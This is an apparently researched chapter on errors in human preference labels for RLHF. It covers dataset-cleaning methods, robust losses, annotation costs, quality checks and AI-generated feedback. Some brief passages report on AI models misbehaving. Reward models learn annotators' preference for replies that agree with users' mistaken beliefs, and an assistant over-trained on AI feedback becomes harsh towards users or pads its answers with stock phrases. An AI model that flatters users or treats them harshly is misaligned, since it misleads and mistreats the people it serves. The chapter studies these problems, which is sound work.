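Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used the committee of eight public reward models described earlier to produce a repaired dataset called HH-Clean. Their rule has three parts:

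- If no model in the committee supports the label, flip it.
- If one to three models support it and the pair is from the harmless split, remove the pair.
- Keep every other pair as it is.

By the committee's counts, this flips about 7% of HH-RLHF's labels, removes about 8% of the pairs and leaves 85% unchanged.

The rule follows from the causes of unreliable labels the team identified. Flipping corrects workers' mistakes, and removal discards harmless-split pairs in which both replies were bad. In the helpful split, low agreement more often reflected differences in taste, so the team kept those pairs to preserve a range of views.

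Flipping a label is sometimes the wrong fix even when the committee is unanimous. In about 18% of the unanimous cases the team analysed, both replies were harmful, false or irrelevant, so flipping the label just marks the other bad reply as preferred.

The team trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original data and on HH-Clean, then had GPT-4o compare the two models' replies to 100 prompts. The HH-Clean model won or tied on 77%. The figure was between 71% and 73% with three other training methods.

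The HH-Clean model won or tied on 77% of prompts, but two equally good models would each score above 50% on this measure because ties count for both. If they tied on 30% of prompts, each would win or tie on 65%. With 100 prompts, sampling error is also about eight points either way. The improvement is probably real, since the HH-Clean model lost on only 23% of prompts, but it is smaller than it appears when 77% is compared with 50%. GPT-4o may also have favoured that model because most of the committee had trained on data labelled by GPT-4.

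A second result is much weaker. The model trained on the original data predicted 72% of test labels correctly and the one trained on HH-Clean predicted 83%, but each was tested on its own test set. The committee had cleaned the second set, which flips or removes many of the labels that a model is likely to get wrong. If the original model matched the original labels on a quarter of the pairs that the committee flipped and half of those it removed, cleaning the test set would raise that model's accuracy from 72% to 78% without any retraining. The team would have to test both models on both sets to separate the effect of cleaner training data from that of a cleaner test set.

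### A comparison of cleaning methods

Two members of the HH-Clean team, Yeh and Li, later compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF and three other datasets (*Clean First, Align Later*, 2025). They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. GPT-4o then compared each resulting model's replies to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, and a separate reward model scored the replies. The table shows some of the results for HH-RLHF.

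| How the method picks pairs | Treatment | Win-or-tie rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | – | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label | Remove | 49.0% | 6.11 |
| | Flip | 57.0% | 5.77 |
| Lowest preference strength, from models trained on the same data | Remove | 68.0% | 6.33 |
| | Flip | 52.0% | 5.25 |
| All of six outside reward models contradict the label | Remove | 61.5% | 6.28 |
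| | Flip | 62.5% | 6.84 |
| Most of the six contradict the label | Remove | 70.5% | 7.29 |
| | Flip | 69.5% | 7.01 |
| Prompt has few topic tags | Remove | 76.0% | 6.72 |

Yeh and Li conclude that removing suspect pairs generally works better than flipping them, and that several judges work better than one. On HH-RLHF, the evidence for removal is mixed, because flipping did at least as well when all six models opposed a label. This supports the first part of the HH-Clean rule. Removal can also make results worse on other datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models opposed cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27.

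A method that does not use the labels achieved the highest win-or-tie rate on HH-RLHF. It uses a language model to tag what each prompt asks for and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. An improvement in the trained model is weak evidence that a method has found the wrong labels, because choosing better prompts can help just as much.

Yeh and Li saw the same thing when they read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added errors.

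### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, leave every label in place and change the loss. They assume that each label has the same chance, ε, of being flipped:

robust loss = ((1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2ε)

L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is what that loss would be if the label were the other way round.

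Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model predicts an 80% chance that a person prefers the chosen reply. The two ordinary losses are −log 0.8, or 0.22, and −log 0.2, or 1.61. The robust loss is

(0.8 × 0.22 − 0.2 × 1.61) / 0.6 = −0.24

An ordinary loss is never negative because it is minus the logarithm of a probability, but the robust loss can be, since it subtracts a second loss that may be larger. The robust loss is meaningful only as an average over correct and flipped labels. Here it is −0.24 if the recorded label is correct and 2.07 if it is flipped. Since 20% of labels are flipped, the average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07, or 0.22, which equals the ordinary loss on a correct label.

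Soft labels use almost the same formula as robust DPO but add the second loss instead of subtracting it. They make the model less confident, whereas robust DPO reverses the drop in confidence that random flips cause.

This correction makes training less stable in one respect. In ordinary DPO, the push from a label fades as the model assigns a higher probability to the labelled preference. Robust DPO adds a constant ε / (1 − 2ε) to that push, or one third when ε is 0.2. In the example, the push rises from 0.20 to 0.53, and it never falls below 0.33 however confident the model becomes. Flipped labels on similar pairs should offset this push, but a large model can avoid that effect by memorising individual pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

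The method also depends on a good estimate of ε. Suppose a developer sets ε to 20% and people truly prefer one reply 90% of the time. If the real noise rate is 30%, the best-fitting model predicts 77%, which is better than the 66% it would predict without any correction. If the real rate is 10%, the formula overcorrects and the best fit would be 103%. Since no probability can reach that, training keeps widening the gap between the replies. Estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 5% to 39%, so a developer could easily set ε too high or too low. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of ε on held-out data, but HH-RLHF's held-out labels contain the same kinds of error.

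Results for robust DPO on HH-RLHF are inconsistent. With ε set to 0.1, it improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B against the dataset's chosen replies by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. But in Yeh and Li's experiments with Llama 3 8B, robust DPO on the uncleaned data gave an average reward of 4.24, compared with 6.00 for ordinary DPO. Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models opposed raised robust DPO's average reward to 5.39, so cleaning still helped even with the robust loss.

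### Playing down labels that the model contradicts

DPO changes the model most on pairs where its current ranking contradicts the label, which is useful when the model is wrong but harmful when the label is wrong. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the loss so that a strong contradiction counts for less. With its usual settings, the weight on a pair falls from 1.00 when the model scores both replies equally to 0.39 when it scores the rejected reply three points higher. In ordinary DPO, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.95 between the same two cases.

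Partway through training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To avoid losing their prompts, it has the model write new replies and pairs them with the original replies, which it marks as preferred. None of this requires an outside model or an exact noise rate, but the developer still has to decide how many pairs to discard.

Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random and trained Mistral 7B on the result. With ROPO, the model's replies beat a reference model's 87.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% with ordinary DPO and 83.2% with robust DPO. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from ROPO's loss, and filtering added less than two points. The main experiments used UltraFeedback and two other datasets, but not HH-RLHF.

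### Errors that cluster on hard pairs

Robust DPO applies the same noise rate to every pair, but annotators make more mistakes when the replies are long, hard to read or close in quality. If the average noise rate is 20%, easy pairs may have a rate of 5% and hard ones 40%, so a single correction is too large for the easy pairs and too small for the hard ones.

A pair can be hard to label because the two replies are equally good, or because one is clearly better but looks worse, such as a brief correction next to a polished falsehood. The damaging errors are on the second kind of pair. When the replies are equally good, people choose each half the time, and random flips leave that share at 50%.

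The December 2025 method of Xu and colleagues, introduced earlier, estimates a separate ε for each pair from features of the replies, including the gap between the model's scores for them. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. A pair's influence falls to zero as its ε rises towards 50%. Above 50%, the pair's influence reverses, which in effect flips the label.

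The method was tested on HH-Golden, the version of HH-RLHF whose "chosen" replies are better. The table shows results for Pythia 1B, a small language model. The win rate compares the trained model with the same model before preference training.

| Labels flipped | Method | Accuracy on clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| | Separate ε for each pair | 99.6% | 88.7% |
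| 20% | Ordinary DPO | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| | Separate ε for each pair | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 40% | Ordinary DPO | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| | Separate ε for each pair | 98.8% | 78.6% |

These gains are large, but the test was unusually favourable. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using the same kinds of feature that their method uses to detect flips. The replaced replies are also so easy to recognise that ordinary DPO was 98.9% accurate without added flips, compared with about 70% for Anthropic's preference model on the original pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about the original workers' mistakes. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, which is closer to ordinary use, the method was more accurate than DPO but had almost the same win rate (66.9% and 67.0%).

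*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, from May 2026, instead looks for labels that conflict with those of similar texts. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions:

1. Software turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
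2. The cost of matching a label with a prediction is the distance between the two texts' meanings plus the difference between the label and the prediction.
3. The method finds the cheapest matching that uses only part of the data, such as 80%.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels and ignores the rest, and the process repeats.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar texts is hard to match, so the method tends to leave it out. The best share of labels to keep is roughly one minus the noise rate, which the developer again has to estimate.

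In tests on HelpSteer with artificially flipped labels, the reward model's average squared error was 0.063 with the method and 0.083 without it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the error to 0.057, compared with 0.089 without it. The team chose datasets with few apparent errors so that the original labels could be treated as correct. For HH-RLHF and SHP, the paper gives only the noise estimates discussed earlier and does not compare reward models trained on either dataset. The method also scores replies one at a time, which suits neither dataset.

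### Repairs that repeat the bias

Most of these methods treat labels that don't fit a pattern as suspect. If the workers shared a bias, though, the unusual labels may be the correct ones. Suppose that when users state a certain mistaken belief, 70% of workers choose the reply that agrees with them. Reward models trained on those choices would learn to favour agreement. Flipping every label that the models contradict would raise the 70% to 100%, and the data would look cleaner. According to the optimal-transport paper, its method may fail when errors are systematic enough to resemble correct labels.

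A legitimate minority view can disappear in the same way. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so a choice that reflects unusual values looks the same as a mistake. Used alone, the new term in ROPO's loss would turn a 51% preference into a prediction of 100%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its less extreme predictions might avoid discrimination against minorities. They also warn that filtering can discard valuable prompts, such as one meant to reduce a model's prejudice about occupations.

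One reply to this objection is to use outside judges that don't depend on the same workers. HH-Clean does this only in part, because five of its eight reward models had HH-RLHF in their training data. Another is to intervene less, as Yeh and colleagues do by keeping low-agreement pairs in the helpful split. Removing a pair is also safer than flipping it, because removal discards the minority's choice without reversing it. These precautions reduce the risk of overwriting good labels, but they can't correct a preference that the workers and the outside models share, such as a liking for long replies.

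### Which repairs have people checked?

HH-Clean has the most direct human evidence, because the 480 new judgements described earlier mostly support flipping the labels that the committee unanimously opposed. But only 40 of the 160 pairs had such labels. With a sample that small, if people agreed with 70% of the flips, the true agreement rate could be from about 56% to 84%. The team also used these judgements to design the rule, and did not report a fresh human check of the finished dataset.

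Yeh and Li compared human judgements with GPT-4o's on 50 pairs of replies from trained models and reported high agreement. This supports their choice of GPT-4o as a judge but doesn't test the repaired labels. They acknowledge that without true labels they can't measure how many errors a method catches or how many good labels it discards. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check their preference scores. The evidence for the other methods comes mainly from tests on deliberately flipped labels and from automated judges.

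A direct test would take random samples of the pairs that a method flipped, removed and kept. Without seeing the old label, people would pick the better reply in each pair or say that the two were equally good or bad. The flipped pairs would show how often the method overwrites a good label, and the kept pairs would show how many errors it misses. With 200 pairs of each kind and three judges per pair, the test would need 1,800 judgements, less than four times as many as the HH-Clean team collected.

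## What does a better human label cost?

A developer with a fixed budget for preference data can spend it on:

- more pairs, each with a single label
- more labels for each pair, which a vote then combines
- better annotators, such as specialists
- more time per label, so that annotators can look things up
- checks on the annotators' work

Collecting more pairs and more votes mainly reduces the effect of random errors. Using expert annotators and giving them time to check facts is more likely to reduce a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers.

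### Prices and pay

Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The price of a single label is harder to find. In a personal blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, jmamath uses a figure of $0.67 per preference pair from a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues. At that price, a million comparisons, roughly what Meta used for Llama 2, would cost $670,000 before project management, and HH-RLHF's 169,352 public pairs would cost about $113,000. These are estimates, not records of what Meta or Anthropic paid.

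Figures are lacking partly because vendors keep them private. In its answers to a 2024 conference checklist, the chip company NVIDIA declined to disclose the hourly or total pay for annotators of its HelpSteer2 dataset because its vendor, Scale AI, considered the information commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave no amounts either, though Bai and colleagues say it raised the rate per task when a slower model made tasks take longer, and often paid bonuses to workers who ran into technical problems.

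Wages limit how carefully an annotator can work for a given price. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, $0.67 pays for 2 minutes and 41 seconds of work. That is enough time to read two short replies and choose one, but not to find out which of two answers about mortgage law is correct. Half an hour of checking would cost $7.50 per pair.

### One label or three

Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time, which is realistic for HH-RLHF if Anthropic's researchers and workers were equally fallible. If three annotators label the same pair and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

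0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%

The noise rate ε therefore falls from 25% to 15.6%. The number of pairs needed to detect a slight preference grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², as explained earlier. Compared with error-free labels, single labels require 4 times as many pairs and triple labels about 2.1 times as many. But each triple-labelled pair needs three labels, so triple labelling takes about 6.3 times as many labels, compared with 4 times for single labelling. Single labels are therefore cheaper if the pairs themselves cost nothing.

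If a new pair costs c times as much as a label, the two plans cost the same when

4(c + 1) = 2.12(c + 3)

which gives a c of about 1.25. Three labels per pair are better value only if a new pair costs more than that. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Labels needed, one per pair | Labels needed, three per pair | Break-even price of a new pair, in labels |
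|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 25.0 | 34.2 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 6.3 | 9.3 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 4.0 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.10 |

Repeat labels are a better buy when annotators are less accurate, but the break-even price never drops below 0.6 labels as long as annotators do better than chance.

A new pair usually costs little when a developer already has the prompts and a language model writes the replies. It is expensive if a doctor has to write the question. HH-RLHF falls in between, because its workers wrote their own messages. Suppose a message takes two minutes to write and the replies take one minute to compare. Producing the pair then takes as long as two labels, which favours triple labelling. But a second annotator would first have to read a conversation that the original worker already knew. If that adds a minute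 to each extra label, single labels become cheaper again.

A buyer can also get the same majority label for less by collecting two labels and paying for a third only when they differ. If each label has a 75% chance of being correct, this takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair instead of 3, and the break-even price falls from 1.25 labels to 0.54.

### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half. The average is still 75%, but a majority of three is right on 78.4% of pairs instead of 84.4%. The extra votes add little because a single annotator is usually right on the easy pairs, while the hard pairs need far more than three votes.

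Shared bias is a more serious problem. If a well-written but false response persuades 60% of annotators, a single label on that pair is right 40% of the time, and a majority vote of three annotators is right only 35% of the time.

Whether it is worth paying annotators to spend longer on each label depends on whether their errors are random or biased. Suppose a one-minute label costs $0.25 and is right 75% of the time, while a five-minute label costs $1.25 and is right 95% of the time. If all the errors are random and the response pairs are free, the quick labels are the better purchase, at $1.00 per unit of information against $1.54. But if annotators working quickly consistently favour polished falsehoods, collecting more quick labels will not correct the model, and the slower labels are worth the extra money. It therefore makes sense to pay for checking on factual questions, where annotators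 are likely to share a mistake, and to use quick labels for matters such as tone.

### Quantity against quality in general

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove a general result for test sets. If the aim is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, a large labelling budget is best spent on one label per example. (A classifier here is any model that chooses between two answers, as a reward model does when it ranks a pair.)

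Their first argument is short. Let q be an annotator's accuracy. Taking a majority of three multiplies the better classifier's expected lead on each example by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is at most 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many examples improves the ratio of the lead to random variation by √3, or about 1.73. The extra examples therefore win at every level of accuracy above 50%. This argument compares approximate bounds, so Dorner and Hardt also give a full proof for large budgets. For small ones, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception.

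The result can fail if new examples are expensive, if annotators' mistakes favour the worse classifier, or if the aim is to measure a model's exact accuracy instead of ranking it. The second condition is a concern for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. If the model has learned the workers' liking for agreement, that bias will raise its score on test labels from the same workers. Dorner and Hardt also recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample to find out where the instructions are unclear.

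For training data, the evidence is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that single labels on more examples worked better when fine-tuning language models with realistic levels of noise. They also cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that several labels per example worked better for some decision trees, which are simpler models, when labels were very noisy. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained models to compare poker hands and to recognise handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones. That fits the direction of the table above, though neither task closely resembles comparing two replies.

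The benefit of cheap labels also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested mixtures of cheap, weak labels and expensive, accurate ones on language tasks with two possible answers. With one of its training methods and a budget of $65, accuracy was 75% if weak labels cost one cent each but 54% if they cost 50 cents. With $1,025, the price of weak labels made almost no difference (82% and 81%), presumably because the larger budget could buy enough accurate labels.

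### Anthropic's bet, and why golden labels failed

In 2022 Anthropic prioritised the variety and volume of its data over validating the labels. That choice makes sense if the workers' errors were mostly random, because 169,000 single labels carry more information than 56,000 majority votes. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors the workers shared, such as the preference for replies with broken links.

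The standard way to catch such errors is with golden labels, answers that researchers have worked out carefully for a small set of examples. Annotators receive these examples mixed in with their normal work, along with some that other annotators also label. The researchers compare each person's answers with the golden labels and with the other annotators' answers. New annotators learn to match the experienced ones.

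Anthropic tried part of this method by having workers review each other's conversations, rating both the conversation as a whole and each choice between replies. According to Bai and colleagues, agreement between the reviewer and the original worker was a poor guide to the conversation's quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

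Suppose reviewers agree with 80% of one worker's choices about recipes and 60% of an equally skilled worker's choices about inheritance law. A rule that dismisses anyone below 70% would remove the second worker and lose the conversations that are hardest to replace. Anthropic also updated its models often, which changed the replies workers were comparing, so scores from different months were not directly comparable.

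The company considered judging workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these scores did not match its spot checks of the workers' own conversations. The spot checks mainly assessed writing and conversation, which may be different skills from reviewing, so the mismatch doesn't show that reviewing is a bad test of judgement.

Giving every worker the same set of pairs would have removed the differences in difficulty, and it could have tested for specific shared mistakes. For example, twenty pairs in which one reply contained a dead link would have quickly shown which workers were clicking links. But a fixed set would not have shown how well workers judged replies to their own questions, which was the actual task.

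### How many checks does it take?

An expert can review a sample of each annotator's labels, but preference labels reveal little about effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers a share η of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. The chance that the annotator agrees with an expert is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 1 if everyone always prefers the same reply and 0 if every pair divides people evenly.

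Suppose that on a typical pair, 75% of careful people prefer the same reply, and the expert has a 75% chance of preferring it too. Then c is 0.25. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 60% of the time. It would take about 4,100 checks to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks any method could need, even with perfect knowledge of what the population prefers. On three of four datasets, the minimum was roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Liu and colleagues point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and a company can afford to have experts check several hundred of them, it could have those experts do the labelling instead.

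Their cheaper alternative is to give annotators some pairs twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, an annotator who is careful on only 80% of pairs will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two kinds of annotator apart. That adds 11% to the cost of having someone label 1,000 pairs. The saving is much smaller if careful annotators repeat their choice only 75% of the time because many pairs are close, since about 860 repeated pairs are then needed.

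As noted earlier, repeats cannot expose a consistent bias, so they detect only carelessness.

### Golden questions and bonuses

A golden question for preference data needs an answer that nearly everyone would accept, and it has to look like an ordinary task. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to find such questions, choosing the pairs where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets tested, the model matched more than 90% of the human labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest that companies have human experts review the selection and use between a few tens and a hundred questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

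They compared these questions with a common survey check that tells people which option to select, using 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. For each kind of question, they compared annotators who got every check right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger for the realistic questions, so those were better at identifying good annotators. This is to be expected, because a careless annotator can easily spot an instruction to pick the first option, follow it, and go back to clicking at random.

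Pairs on which a reward model is very confident are mostly easy, so using them to test annotators shows who is paying attention, not who can recognise a convincing falsehood. If the reward model favours long replies, some golden answers will be wrong, and annotators who choose correctly will lose marks. Human review is therefore important, particularly if pay depends on the results.

Both papers also study how to tie pay to these checks. The obvious scheme is a fixed bonus for passing, but a careful annotator may fail a short test through bad luck. Longer tests help less than one might expect, because annotators can predict the result more reliably and so have an incentive to do just enough to pass.

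*How Humans Help LLMs* models how far a company's outcome falls short of what it could achieve if it saw everyone's effort directly. With n checked labels, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a fixed bonus, but in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with pay that rises with quality. The model assumes that annotators dislike risk and choose their effort in their own interest. The Prolific experiment compared types of question, not types of pay, so it does not show how much labels improve when a company pays for quality.

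### A dataset that bought several labels

*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes the opposite approach to Anthropic's. NVIDIA engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. At least three of them scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Each annotation then went through at least two human reviews. Scale AI also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others.

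The table shows the weighted kappa between annotators at each stage.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the increase probably reflects better work, because the team clarified how its guidelines applied to awkward cases. But some of it comes from the selection. When a reply had five annotators, the team kept the three who agreed most, and at the end it dropped about 10% of the samples because their annotators still disagreed. Selection like this can produce agreement from nothing. Among any five people tossing coins, at least three get the same result, so keeping the best-matching three would always give perfect agreement. The published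 kappas therefore overstate how reliable a typical annotator was. (Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 for the same dataset, given earlier, is much lower, perhaps because it concerns preferences between two replies.)

The finished dataset has 10,681 pairs, about a sixteenth as many as HH-RLHF, but it took a lot of labelling. Each of its 21,362 replies has three annotations, which makes about 64,000, and the team excluded roughly half of what it collected. It therefore collected around 128,000 annotations, each covering five qualities, compared with 169,000 single choices in HH-RLHF.

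The team trained reward models on several datasets, each starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested them on RewardBench. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per reply.

| RewardBench accuracy | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Hard chat | 54.6% | 59.7% | 80.3% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 56.8% | 92.8% |
| Reasoning | 65.6% | 54.9% | 90.7% |
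| Overall | 73.9% | 66.1% | 88.8% |

HelpSteer2 was much better on everything except ordinary chat, where the other two did slightly better. This shows that a small, carefully checked dataset can beat a large unchecked one, but the extra labels may not be the reason, because HelpSteer2's replies also came from newer and more varied models, and most of its prompts came from real ChatGPT users. Wang and colleagues also searched for the weighting of the five scores that did best on RewardBench itself, although for a larger model this added only about one percentage point over using helpfulness alone. A fair test would train one reward model on the three-person averages and another on single annotations of three times as many replies from the same source.

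Buyers can also have people check and correct only the labels most likely to be wrong, as *RLTHF* does. If a tenth of the pairs contain half the errors, checking that tenth finds five times as many errors per hour as checking pairs at random.

### Labels that cost almost nothing

At the other extreme, the Reddit users who wrote and voted on the comments in SHP were unpaid, so Stanford had to cover only the cost of collecting and processing 385,563 pairs. It gathered them under Reddit's standard terms, with no separate agreement. Reddit has since restricted the use of its data, so a new project might not get similar data as cheaply.

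Using more labels did not always produce a better model, even when the labels were free. Stanford trained a model on the askculinary data using only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and at most five pairs from any post. Compared with a model trained without those limits, it was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and about as good on the rest. It improved on close pairs even though its smaller training set contained none with a ratio below 2. The excluded close pairs may have been mostly noise, or the limit of five may have stopped the model from memorising comments that appeared many times. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both things at once. It also covered only one subreddit, and the test labels were themselves votes.

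Discarding data this way is easy when the data was free. The SteamSHP models trained on about a third of the pairs available to them. A developer who paid $0.67 per pair and kept only a third would spend about $2 per pair kept.

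## When can AI labels replace human ones?

In December 2022, eight months after the HH-RLHF paper, Anthropic trained an assistant without human labels for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept the crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness but used a language model to decide which of two replies was less harmful. Researchers call these labels AI feedback. Later evidence suggests that AI feedback can replace quick crowdworker judgements on tasks such as summarising and everyday conversation. It is a weaker substitute when labelling requires careful fact-checking, or when the aim is to learn what a particular group of people wants.

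### From a written principle to a label

Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution. Each label then took four steps:

1. A model writes two replies to a red-teaming prompt.
2. A program picks one of the principles at random. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and both replies as a multiple-choice question, after a few worked examples.
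4. The program reads the probabilities that the feedback model gives to the answers "A" and "B", and rescales them to add up to 1.

label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.36 and "B" 0.12, the label is 75% for A. The reward model then learns to predict 75%, which corresponds to scoring A higher than B by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. This label records how close the decision was, while a label in HH-RLHF records only which reply won. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1.

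The team also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering. It usually assigned a probability close to 100% to the reply it had argued for, so the label no longer showed which decisions were close. The team therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap between the two replies' scores at or below 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

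The feedback model labelled 182,831 pairs, more than the entire public release of HH-RLHF. People still wrote the principles and worked examples, and their helpfulness labels had trained the model that wrote out its reasoning.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished assistants found the one trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. But the comparison was unfair to the human labels. Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer replies in which the assistant explained its objections over equally harmless but evasive ones. The human labels came from the earlier project, which had no such rule and probably rewarded evasiveness. The assistants also had different starting points, because the one trained on AI feedback was first trained on its own rewritten replies.

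AI labels are easier to replace than human ones when the instructions change. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive replies, it could write new principles and generate new labels, but the old human labels still reflected the old instructions. But with too much training on AI feedback, the assistant became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-teaming prompts.

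### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a fairer comparison at Google. They had the language model PaLM 2 relabel pairs from the base batches of HH-RLHF and from OpenAI's summarisation data. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a small language model, and asked people to judge the results.

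| Human judgement of the trained model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to red-teaming prompts judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two models directly, they preferred the summaries from the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so neither kind of label had a clear advantage. Correcting for length reduced both models' lead over the starting model, especially on summaries, but the two stayed about level.

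The 12-point difference on harmlessness is harder to interpret because raters judged each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. An improvement is still plausible, since PaLM 2 did the same task as the original workers, picking the more harmful reply, and may have done it more consistently.

With the best instructions tested, PaLM 2 agreed with the workers on 69.1% of helpful pairs and 72.1% of harmless ones. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the AI labels, because the workers made mistakes too. If PaLM 2's mistakes were independent of the workers', 69.1% agreement would mean that it was right on 71% of helpful pairs if the workers mislabelled 5% of them, and on 88% if they mislabelled 25%. In the second case, PaLM 2 would be well above the workers' own accuracy of 75%.

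The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices on helpful pairs better than the one trained on AI labels (76.0% against 67.8%), yet people liked the resulting language models equally. The first reward model had presumably learned some of the workers' habits, which help to predict their choices but don't make replies better.

Lee and colleagues also compared AI labels with votes on SHP. After they corrected for length, neither produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model, so SHP offers little evidence on whether AI labels are as good as votes.

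"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label costs $0.06, compared with the $0.67 for a human label used in the previous section. The AI figure covers asking about each pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped. At that price, relabelling all of HH-RLHF's public pairs would cost about $10,000. The eleven-to-one ratio is rough because the AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and the human figure comes from a price list.

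A developer can also skip the labels and have a language model score replies directly during training. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way to the starting model's summaries 74% of the time. When the same small language model instead supplied labels to train a reward model, the figure was 68%. Lambert describes how AI feedback has since spread from preference labelling to evaluating finished models and training models against written marking criteria.

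### Sending people the hard pairs

Instead of choosing between people and AI, a developer can have a model label everything and pay people to correct its likely mistakes. The method in *RLTHF* works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores both replies in each pair. The team sorts the pairs by the score gap, r_chosen − r_rejected.
3. Where the gap is large and positive, GPT-4o's label stays. Where it is strongly negative, the reward model firmly contradicts the label, and the team flips it without asking anyone.
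4. People label a batch of the pairs just above that cut-off, where the reward model is unsure or mildly disagrees.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with the larger gaps. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones.
6. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

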